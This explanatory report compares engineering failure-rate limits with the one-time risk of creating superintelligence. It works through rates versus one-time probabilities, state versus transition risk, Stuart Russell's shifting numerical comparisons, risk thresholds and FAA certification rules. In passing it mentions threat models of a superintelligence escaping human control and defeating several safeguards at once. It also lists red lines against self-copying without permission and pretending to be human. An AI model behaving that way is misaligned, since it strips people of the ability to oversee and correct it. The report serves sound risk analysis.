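# Engineering failure rates and the one-time risk of creating superintelligence

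## Rates, failures on demand and one-time risks

Engineers usually state safety requirements for aircraft, reactors and other dangerous machines as rates. In aviation the familiar limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours; nuclear regulators count severe accidents per year of reactor operation. Writers on artificial intelligence have compared such limits with the risk of creating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in practically every cognitive task. Many of them fear that the first such system could escape human control and cause human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent. They usually describe this catastrophe as happening once or not at all, though people dispute whether superintelligence would arrive at a single moment. Can people use a limit "per flight hour" or "per year" to decide how much risk to accept in creating superintelligence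 once?

A failure rate can't be compared with a probability by itself, because the two have different units. Similarly, nobody can say whether 60 kilometres an hour is more or less than 200 kilometres without knowing the travel time. The comparison requires the amount of operation over which the rate applies, and that amount isn't obvious for a one-time event that has no operating hours.

A rate, or frequency, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of operation the count covers. A cyclist who gets one puncture every 2,000 kilometres on average has a puncture rate of 0.0005 per kilometre, and the exposure is the distance ridden. The same rate can be written as 5 per 10,000 kilometres, so a rate is not a probability, which can't exceed 1.

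A smoke alarm needs a different measure, because it sits idle for years and only has to work when there is a fire. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety system fails when it is needed. If 2 alarms in 100 stay silent when smoke reaches them, that probability is 0.02, with no unit of time. Multiplying it by the frequency of fires gives a rate. A house that catches fire once in 200 years, with an alarm like that, has a fire with no alarm about once in 10,000 years.

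A one-time probability is the chance that a single event ends in disaster. Suppose a family hires a crane to lift a grand piano through a third-floor window, and the crew puts the chance of dropping it at 1 in 500. It makes no sense to ask "1 in 500 per what?" because the lift happens only once. The crew can at least base its figure on other piano lifts. For something nobody has ever done, a one-time probability is still meaningful, but it has to be estimated without a record of past attempts.

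### From a rate to a probability

Given a rate and an exposure, the chance of at least one failure follows in a few steps. Cut the exposure into n short slices, so short that each holds at most one failure. The chance of a failure in any one slice is then rate × exposure ÷ n. If the slices are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rate × exposure ÷ n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices shrink this approaches exp(−rate × exposure). So:

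P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

When the product of rate and exposure is small, P is nearly equal to the product, and the error is about half the product's square. A product of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00995, and a product of 0.1 gives 0.095. The approximation is no longer accurate when the product reaches 1, because it gives a probability of 1 when the true figure is 0.63.

A water pump that fails on average once in ten years of running has a failure rate of 0.1 per pump-year. The chance that it fails within a year is 9.5 per cent, within ten years 63 per cent, and within thirty years 95 per cent. A water company with a hundred such pumps accumulates a hundred pump-years of exposure each year. It should expect ten failures a year, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none, and it can repair the failed pumps and keep operating.

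Those numbers depend on three assumptions, all less certain than the arithmetic. The first is that the failure rate is constant, whereas real pumps tend to fail more often when new and again when worn. The second is that failures are independent, which would be false if several pumps had seals from the same bad batch or a pumping station flooded. The third is that the other ninety-nine pumps keep running after one breaks. This assumption is easy to miss because it belongs to the rate and not to the exponential. A rate of "ten failures per hundred pump-years" is meaningful only if more failures can follow the first. If the first broken pump destroyed all the others, the company could never count more than one failure.

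A more general form of the formula works without the first assumption. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper on whether faster technological progress endangers civilisation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the rate change over time. They call it the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per period. The chance that civilisation lasts to a given date is exp(−A), where A is the area under the hazard curve up to that date. With a constant rate, A is rate × exposure. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however low the rate starts. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the total area is finite.

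There is only one civilisation rather than a fleet, so nobody can learn the rate by counting failures. Sometimes a long record of survival can be used instead. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, made this argument in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly two in a billion, so the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes must be far lower, provided it hasn't been rising. Ord thinks the record supports a risk below 1 in 2,000 per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a fuller analysis, which Ord co-wrote, that puts the natural rate below 1 in 870,000 per year. None of this applies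 to superintelligence, because humanity was never exposed to it during those 2,000 centuries.

### State risk and transition risk

In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, which is the distinction that matters most here. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, Ord calls step risk "transition risk", which is now the more common name and the one this report uses from here on. Bostrom seems to have been the first to set out the distinction properly, though the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists a 2013 text by Nick Beckstead as an earlier mention.

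Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, if nobody deflects asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. The formula describes this, with years of waiting as the exposure. A transition risk begins only when the transition does, and its total doesn't in general depend on how long the transition takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the two as curves of cumulative risk. The state risk climbs steadily, while the risk from the first superintelligence jumps when the system arrives and then probably goes flat, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent further ones.

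*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the decision to launch a superintelligence with a heart patient's decision about surgery, which involves both kinds of risk. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and this risk accumulates. The operation carries a much larger one-time risk, but if it succeeds, the daily risk drops. Delaying surgery by six months exposes the patient to six more months of the daily risk. How the delay affects the risk of the operation depends on what happens in the meantime. For example, a more skilful surgeon may become available.

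Waiting always adds to a state risk as long as the rate is above zero, but it may leave a transition risk unchanged, reduce it or raise it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Chad Jones in which developing each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If every such experiment has its own fixed chance of ending in catastrophe, changing the dates doesn't affect the total risk, and only cancelling some of the experiments lowers it. Waiting may reduce the risk if people use the time to work out how to keep the new system under control. It may also raise the risk, and Bostrom warns that badly run pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. According to the EA Forum entry, there is therefore no presumption for or against delaying a transition. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, drew the practical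 conclusion that state risks should be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed sustainably. That is a fair rule of thumb when making a transition safer takes time and people use the time to do so.

A minimal model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), describes the trade-off between the background hazard and the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose the background hazard is constant, and let p be the chance that a launch at time t goes well. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then exp(−hazard × t) × p. Waiting improves this chance as long as the proportional growth rate of p exceeds the hazard rate. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and p at 90 per cent, waiting another year helps if it raises p above about 90.09 per cent. The calculation uses both the hazard rate and the one-time probability, but in different places, and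 never compares them directly.

The size of the state risk depends on whether it is measured by the survival of humanity or by the deaths of individuals. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, in 2014 he judged the risks of remaining in the pre-AI world to be low compared with the risk of the step itself. He was considering the survival of humanity. In the 2026 paper he asks what is best for people now alive, 170,000 of whom die every day, and by that measure the loss from waiting is enormous. Both works distinguish state risks from step risks in the same way, but the rate used for the state risk can differ by several orders of magnitude.

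A one-time risk can also look like a rate when it isn't one. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of humanity creating something more intelligent than itself this century, and an 80 per cent chance of surviving that transition in charge of its own future. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of failure if the transition happens, and half of that gives his figure of 10 per cent for the century. Humanity goes through the transition only once, so if the odds of surviving it stay at 80 per cent, the total risk can never rise above 20 per cent, however many centuries go by. Treating the 10 per cent as a rate of 0.1 per century and putting ten centuries into the formula would wrongly give 63 per cent. The 20 per cent is the relevant risk when deciding whether to go ahead, because the 10 per cent also allows for the chance that the transition won't happen this century.

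### Chance, and not knowing

The crane crew's 1 in 500 risk of dropping the piano could come from chance, such as a gust of wind that catches the piano on some lifts and not on others. It could also reflect the crew's uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether the hook was cracked before they arrived. The difference hardly matters for a single lift, because the probability that the piano falls is 1 in 500 either way.

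Whether a risk recurs with each use matters a great deal over many uses. Suppose a machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. Over a hundred uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that the design is fatally wrong, in a way that would show on the first use, and a 99 per cent chance that it is sound. Over a hundred uses, the chance of a failure is still 1 per cent. Building a hundred copies doesn't change that figure, because they all share the same design. One safe use would show that the design is sound, whereas in the first case the hundredth use would still carry a 1 per cent risk after ninety-nine safe ones.

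The formula assumes independence, so it fits failures caused by wind or worn seals but not a design that is either sound or flawed from the start. Much of the worry about superintelligence seems to concern the second kind of failure. Whether a system has goals that would lead it to disempower humans is mostly settled before anyone launches it, though circumstances after launch may add some element of chance.

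Tests can reduce uncertainty about a fixed fact without changing the machine. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's true probability of catastrophe is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, which are equally likely at the start and average 50 per cent. The system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true probability of catastrophe. Leaving aside the safety work that goes on between tests in the model, a single pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and a single fail raises it to about 80. Bostrom notes that the tests usually can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are better at identifying clearly terrible systems.

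Only launching a superintelligence would remove all doubt, but the launch is useless as a test if a bad result is final. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks it would be final because humans control their own future through abilities broadly like intelligence, and a more intelligent creation would end that control. Humans would then have no evident way to correct the mistake and try again.

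This rules out the usual way of estimating a probability. Ord told Fitch that establishing a 1 per cent chance might take a thousand trials with ten bad outcomes, and there is no first existential catastrophe to learn from. He relies instead on what he calls evidential probabilities, which rest on the best available evidence, some inductive reasoning and some thinking ahead. He grants that scientists are less used to working this way and that it can lead to overreaction, since institutions that must never fail even once may become too protective. His own 20 per cent estimate is an evidential probability. Someone else could estimate 2 or 90 per cent from the same evidence, and there would be no count of past failures to check the estimates against.

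## How engineering limits have been quoted against AI

Estimates like Ord's used to circulate mostly among specialists. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. It drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. To show how high such odds are, people often compare them with the limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

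Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made this comparison at least four times between December 2025 and February 2026, and the numbers changed from one occasion to the next.

### Russell's figures

In a December 2025 interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year. Because extinction is worse, he inferred that its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

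That conclusion doesn't follow from his extinction limit. The same article gives estimates of the chance of extinction from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic (25 per cent), Elon Musk (20 per cent) and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (10 per cent). Even the lowest estimate is 10 million times a limit of one in 100 million, and 100 million times a limit of one in a billion. Russell's factor would be right only if the chance of extinction were between 0.01 and 1 per cent.

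Russell's factor can be reproduced by using a limit for meltdowns as the divisor, since 10 per cent divided by one in ten million is one million. The columnist Tanit Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell, at a conference in Munich, put the tolerable risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year, which would give a factor of 100,000. So in December he was probably comparing the risk of extinction with the risk people tolerate for a meltdown, which would have understated his case about a hundredfold.

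The figures in the Munich version are consistent. In Koch's paraphrase, people might accept an extinction risk of one in 100 million, but some chief executives admit to a risk closer to one in ten, which is 10 million times higher.

In New Delhi in February 2026 he went back to the stricter reactor figure. Mint (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk below one in ten million per year, that some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that engineers inside those companies had told him 60 or 70 per cent. "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million," he said. These figures give a factor of one million at 10 per cent and seven million at 70 per cent. A factor of 10 to 50 million would require a probability of extinction between 100 and 500 per cent.

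The calculation works if the limit is one in 100 million and the chance of extinction is between 10 and 50 per cent. Mint's report gives no figure for extinction, but a few weeks earlier Russell had told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that AI companies themselves give figures of 10, 20, 25 and in some cases 50 per cent. He also mentioned Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI and whose estimate runs from 5 to 50 per cent. Russell presumably had the same numbers in mind in New Delhi and left out a step.

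| Report | Meltdown limit, per year | Extinction limit | Russell's factor | 10% ÷ meltdown limit | 10% ÷ extinction limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million | 10 to 100 million |
| Koch | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Mint | 1 in 10 million | none reported | 10 to 50 million | 1 million | – |

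The origin of the extinction limit matters more than the slips. In the December interview Russell made it ten to a hundred times stricter than the meltdown limit, without explaining why. Killing all eight billion people would cause a million times as many deaths as a meltdown that killed 8,000, so an extinction limit set in proportion to deaths would be one in ten trillion per year. In Munich he made the meltdown limit ten times looser but kept the extinction limit at one in 100 million, so he can't have been deriving one from the other by a fixed rule.

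He has another argument for roughly the same number. On 2 December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he testified that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. This comparison has the advantage that both risks are of extinction. However, nobody approved the asteroid risk, and people have lived with it because for nearly all of history they could do nothing about it. It is also a state risk, while the danger in creating superintelligence is at least partly a transition risk.

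Russell gave Handelsblatt another limit, saying that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero. Taken literally, a limit of zero makes it meaningless to say how many times the risk exceeds the limit, because nothing can be divided by zero. The interviewer objected that countries build weapons without demanding zero risk, and Russell agreed that they do.

### A quotient measured in years

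Even the consistent Munich version has a problem with units. Ten per cent is a plain probability. One in 100 million per year, the form Russell used under oath, is a rate. Dividing the first by the second gives:

0.1 ÷ (0.00000001 per year) = 10 million years

Dividing a one-time risk by an annual limit gives a length of time, so the result can't show how many times too dangerous anything is. It changes with the unit of time used for the limit. The same limit is one in a million per century, which lowers the "factor" to 100,000, or about one in 36.5 billion per day, which raises it to 3.65 billion. A real ratio of risks would stay the same, just as a car doing twice the speed limit is doing twice the limit in both miles and kilometres per hour.

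Ten million years is roughly how long people could run a dangerous activity exactly at the limit before its accumulated risk equaled that of the single event. (The exact formula gives 10.5 million.) That is more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

In Whitworth's interview, the words "per year" follow the meltdown limit but not the extinction limit, so Russell may have meant the extinction limit as a one-time chance. If so, the final division is sound and gives a pure number, but the previous step goes from a yearly limit for reactors to a one-time limit for extinction without accounting for the change in units. Either way, someone has to decide how many years' worth of tolerated risk a single event may use up, and none of these statements includes that decision.

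The numerator is also uncertain. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. Russell attributes the 60 or 70 per cent to engineers he doesn't name. He testified that he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates come from, and he described one of 25 per cent as its author's best guess.

### Boarding the plane

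Another popular comparison avoids the trouble with units. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, asks readers whether they would join the test flight of a new plane if its engineers thought it had a 14 per cent chance of crashing. PauseAI presents 14 per cent as the average probability AI researchers give that superintelligence, once built, will lead to very bad outcomes such as extinction. Other people ask the same question with 10 per cent.

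This comparison is between two single events, and both probabilities are conditional, since the plane can crash only if it takes off and the 14 per cent applies only if someone builds the system. An average of 14 per cent can hide strong disagreement. It would also result if one engineer in seven were certain of a crash and the other six were certain of a safe landing, but a passenger who trusted them all equally would still put the risk at 14 per cent.

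Asking whether people would board a plane with a 14 per cent chance of crashing does not establish how much risk is acceptable. Nearly everybody would refuse to board at 14 per cent and agree to at one in a billion, and those figures differ by a factor of 140 million. The question also assumes that staying on the ground is safe. Bostrom's heart patient has no safe alternative and might reasonably accept an operation with a 14 per cent risk of death. People who disagree about whether to board may therefore agree on the 14 per cent but disagree about how bad it is to wait.

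A passenger decides only for himself, but Russell's other favourite image, Russian roulette, covers a risk imposed on other people. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in New Delhi he accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth. One pull of the trigger with one round in six chambers carries a 17 per cent risk, which is close to the estimates he quotes and is a one-time risk, not an annual rate. He objects there more to the lack of consent than to the size of the risk.

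In the December interview Russell changed the aeroplane analogy so that the whole world boards a plane that never lands and must work perfectly for ever, without any earlier trial. The untested take-off is a one-time risk, and the endless flight adds a state risk with unlimited exposure. If the plane met aviation's limit of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour, it would have just under a 1 per cent chance of crashing within a thousand years and would almost certainly crash within a million. That limit is far too loose for a flight that never ends, which may be why Russell sometimes asks for certainty and sometimes for one in 100 million.

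### Every limit on one scale

Some people have listed the limits used in many industries and put the risk from AI at the end. One such table, posted on an online forum, gives each risk in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. A risk of one in a million is about −6. Catastrophic failures of airliner systems must stay below −9, a drug impurity may add a lifetime cancer risk of −5, and American highway bridges have a target of −3.63. The Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, had an estimated 1 in 16 chance of collapse per year, or −1.18, which the people responsible for it found intolerable. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would be −0.95, worse than all of these.

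The scale makes the pattern easy to see, but its entries have different units. The aviation figure is per flight hour, the skyscraper's is per year, the drug's is per lifetime, and others are per rocket launch or per demand on a safety system. For example, the bridge target covers a service life of 75 years, but the compiler also gives it as −5.51 per year, so the same bridge built to the same standard can appear at two places on the scale that differ by a factor of 75.

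An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at one failure per billion hours has a yearly risk of three in a million (a base-10 logarithm of −5.52), practically the same as the bridge's. Aviation's limit looks about 3,000 times stricter than the yearly bridge figure because it is stated per hour. The order of the rows therefore depends partly on the units each industry uses. The aviation limit also applies to only one defined kind of failure, and an aircraft has many, so its total allowed risk is higher.

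Lifetime targets are the engineering limits closest to a one-time probability. They allow a bridge about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failing during its service life. A 10 per cent chance of losing everybody is 430 times that, and this time the ratio has no units. It is much smaller than Russell's factor of millions, but it compares the loss of a bridge with the loss of everybody.

### Why the comparison may survive its arithmetic

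Russell could concede every point about units and still argue that the gap between the limit and the risk is too large for units to matter. If the single event is allowed a century's worth of risk at one in 100 million per year, the limit is one in a million. A 10 per cent risk is 100,000 times that limit, and even a 0.1 per cent risk is a thousand times too high. Closing the gap by changing units would mean counting one launch as millions of years of exposure. A more promising objection seems to be that a yearly limit for power stations, which societies could replace, is the wrong place to start.

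Russell's main concern is the burden of proof. In Munich he argued that developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to pace its progress, Russell told NDTV that slowing down was the wrong way to think about it. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties. He gave aeroplanes and medicines as models, because nobody may sell a plane and fill it with passengers until it meets the requirements.

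With the burden of proof on developers, his argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk, and it would hold even if the well-known 10 per cent figure were badly wrong. He testified that putting a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction is very difficult, partly because people don't understand how the systems work, and that nothing the chief executives say gives reason to believe the risk is anywhere near 1 in 100 million. These statements are consistent, because a developer who can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk can't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100 million.

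If no method can show that something nobody has ever built meets such a low limit on risk, requiring AI to meet that limit amounts to a ban. Supporters of the requirement then have to defend a ban, including whatever people lose by waiting. Russell rejects the word "ban" and told Handelsblatt that the open letter he signed was not meant as a demand for prohibition. He said its aim was that AI at or above the human level should come only when scientists are convinced that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. He thinks that is achievable. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he urges researchers to stop trying to make existing systems safe and instead build systems that are safe by construction, which would need no testing if the builders did their job right. He says AI will have to become much more like aviation and nuclear power.

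He points out one difference between them himself. "Safe" is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which shouldn't touch the ground unless someone wants it to. People can use a general AI system in countless ways and it can do harm in as many, so he doubts that anyone can write a full definition. Instead he proposes behavioural red lines, with no probability attached: a system must never copy itself without permission, pretend to be human or advise terrorists on biological weapons.

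### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In an interview with NDTV at the New Delhi summit, Russell also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Risk managers call this a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a given harm can be if an activity is to go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined whether developers of the most capable general-purpose systems should use such thresholds. At the time, these companies didn't seem to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

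Koessler and colleagues cite some of the same industries as Russell but include the units. American aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The British figures apply to the risk of a person's death, not the risk of a meltdown.

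Their own examples for AI have no unit of time. They imagine a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of a certain cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points, or a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon when it releases a model. They think much of the danger comes from a few big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A limit per decision is a one-time probability, so it could be compared directly with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, although a company that made many such decisions would also need a limit on the total.

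Even so, they advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, rather than on risk thresholds. Capability thresholds are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies that use them. They argued that a strict numerical limit on risk would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate. It is much easier to test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon than to estimate how many people will die as a result.

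Risk thresholds would still be used in this scheme to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and finally estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. The test would measure capability, but the threshold would be based on a probability. Koessler and colleagues warn that without that step, two capability thresholds that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of risk. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct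 role.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found unresolved problems at every stage of conventional risk management, from setting criteria for acceptable risk to judging whether a system meets them. Researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, but developers' emerging safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. Most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones.

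Some of the difficulty in applying these limits to AI arises before anyone estimates a probability. Risk management normally begins by defining a product's purpose, its boundaries and how people might misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend on its prompts and on the tools and software users connect to it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer without such a list can't add up the risks, so it has no total to compare with a limit such as one in 100 million.

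## Aviation's one in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft manufacturers have to list how each function of a new airliner could fail and what the failure would do to the aircraft and the people on board. Most AI developers have no such list. Each entry is called a failure condition and describes one way the systems can fail, together with its effect. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition.

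The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of airliner may carry passengers. Its regulation on aircraft systems requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but leaves the numerical limit to guidance. The current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that they comply. "Catastrophic" means at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Limits are looser for milder failures. A condition that could injure passengers may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a small number of them no more than about once in 10 million. All the limits are approximate, and the FAA may still accept a calculated rate of three in a billion for a catastrophic condition.

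### From one in a million to one in a billion

The number goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were setting standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, the regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. So they wanted catastrophic failure conditions in Concorde's systems to occur, in total, less than once in 10 million hours.

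At first they set no limit for any one catastrophic condition. But adding up every hazard to check the total turned out to be laborious and rather impractical. When the regulators carried the Concorde standard over into the general British requirements, they assumed that an aircraft would have no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

1 per million hours × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 per billion hours

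The first figure describes accidents broadly, the second is a rough estimate, and the third is a round number that made the paperwork manageable. Some accounts of the derivation start from about four accidents per million hours, which the same steps turn into four in a billion. The result is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The FAA adopted the British values in 1982 and still uses them. Its reason is that aircraft designed using these values and other methods have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason, but nobody had it in the 1960s. Most of the evidence for the limit comes from the decades of flying that followed, when regulators could have tightened it if too many aircraft had crashed.

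People who quote one in a billion as the risk that aviation accepts are therefore quoting a hundredth of a tenth of the accident rate the British started from. The FAA warns that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. They don't cover the strength of the airframe, sabotage or an engine that bursts and throws out fragments. The estimates of AI risk in comparisons like Russell's are totals that cover every way a superintelligence could destroy humanity. The aviation figure closest in scope is the starting rate of one severe accident per million hours, which is a thousand times higher than the one-in-a-billion limit. However, that rate was an estimate of how often aircraft crashed, not a limit.

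### Hours that are not really hours

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the chance of the failure on a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If a condition has a chance of five in a billion on a five-hour flight, its average is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit.

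Dividing the risk by the length of the flight works well for a failure that could happen at any time in the air, but it would work badly for one that matters only during landing. A flight has only one landing, however long it lasts, so this method would allow an airliner making ten-hour flights ten times as much risk per landing as one making one-hour flights.

The FAA's guidance rules this out. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, engineers must take the chance of failure per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight is, which changes the unit but not the number. The limit for a failure that matters only during landing is therefore in effect one in a billion per landing, although the table still lists it as a rate per hour.

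So aviation does have something like a limit for a single event. Its units would also fit the launch of a superintelligence, but the British chose the limit knowing that landings are repeated and their risks add up, whereas the launch would happen only once. An airliner that flies 90,000 hours in flights of two and a half hours lands 36,000 times. At one in a billion per landing, the risk from one such condition over the aircraft's life is about 1 in 28,000.

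### How a design gets to one in a billion

No manufacturer can fly a prototype long enough to observe a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA gives an example with flights of two and a half hours, in which two parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe. The first part fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing on a given flight is 1 in 4 million. The second fails once in 250,000 hours, but nobody notices until a mechanic checks it, every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has already failed is 0.4 per cent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour, so two parts with fairly ordinary failure rates can together meet the limit.

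The FAA would still reject this design, because it now requires the chance of such a hidden failure to be no higher than 1 in 1,000. It introduced this limit in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule it wrote partly because weak standards for undetected failures had contributed to accidents and lesser incidents. Before then, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe.

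The multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent. Leaking fluid might ruin both parts, or both might rely on the same sensor. Engineers therefore look for common causes, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

For single failures, the FAA relies on an older rule that doesn't use probability. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive. Manufacturers normally can't avoid this requirement by arguing that a part will fail only once in a trillion hours. The one exception is a failure that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure can occur. Much of aviation's safety probably comes from this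 rule rather than from the one-in-a-billion figure.

The rule doesn't depend on hours flown, so it carries over to a one-time event more easily than the limit does. For example, a regulator could require that a superintelligence stay under control even if any one safeguard fails. It would be hard to show that the other safeguards are independent, since a system clever enough to defeat one might defeat the rest in the same way.

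### What approving an aircraft accepts

When the FAA approves a type of aircraft, it makes one decision that covers every flight the type will ever make. The probability of catastrophe it accepts for each failure condition at the limit is 1 − exp(−rate × exposure), where the rate is the hourly limit and the exposure is the fleet's total flight hours. Over 10 million fleet hours, a single failure condition at the limit has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

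The fleet of a successful modern airliner flies far more than that. In 2018 the FAA expected the Boeing 737 MAX fleet to have 4,800 aircraft and a life of about 30 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on its investigation of the aircraft. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the total would be 432 million hours.

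| Exposure | One condition at the limit | A hundred conditions at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One flight of 2.5 hours | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 4 million |
| One aircraft, 90,000 hours | 1 in 11,000 | 0.9% |
| A fleet flying 10 million hours | 1% | 63% |
| A fleet flying 432 million hours | 35% | almost certain (43 expected) |

Losing forty-three aircraft to systems failures alone would be a very bad record. The limit presumably hasn't led to such records because most failure conditions are much rarer than it allows, and because manufacturers and regulators correct a dangerous condition after the first accident.

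In the last row, the number also doesn't match the words it is supposed to express. The FAA defines an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A 35 per cent chance hardly fits that description, though a 1 per cent chance does. At three in a billion, which the FAA may accept, the chance rises to 73 per cent. For a big fleet, the words are therefore stricter than the number. They are also easier to apply to a one-time event, because "not expected to happen at all" doesn't require a measure of exposure such as flight hours.

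Some of the probabilities in the table are higher than the 10 or 20 per cent that people quote for AI, but they are probabilities of losing one aircraft.

### Errors in the design

The calculation described so far deals with parts that break. The FAA treats an error, such as a mistake in the requirements, design or software, as a possible cause of a failure but not as a failure itself. The rates that engineers multiply are the steady rates at which sound parts fail, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and they don't include the chance that the designers got something wrong.

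Engineers can find design errors in a simple system by testing everything it does, but a complex system can be in too many states for that. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The work has to be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects, and the aviation industry has detailed standards for how to do it with software. This work produces what the FAA calls an adequate level of confidence, but it doesn't produce a probability.

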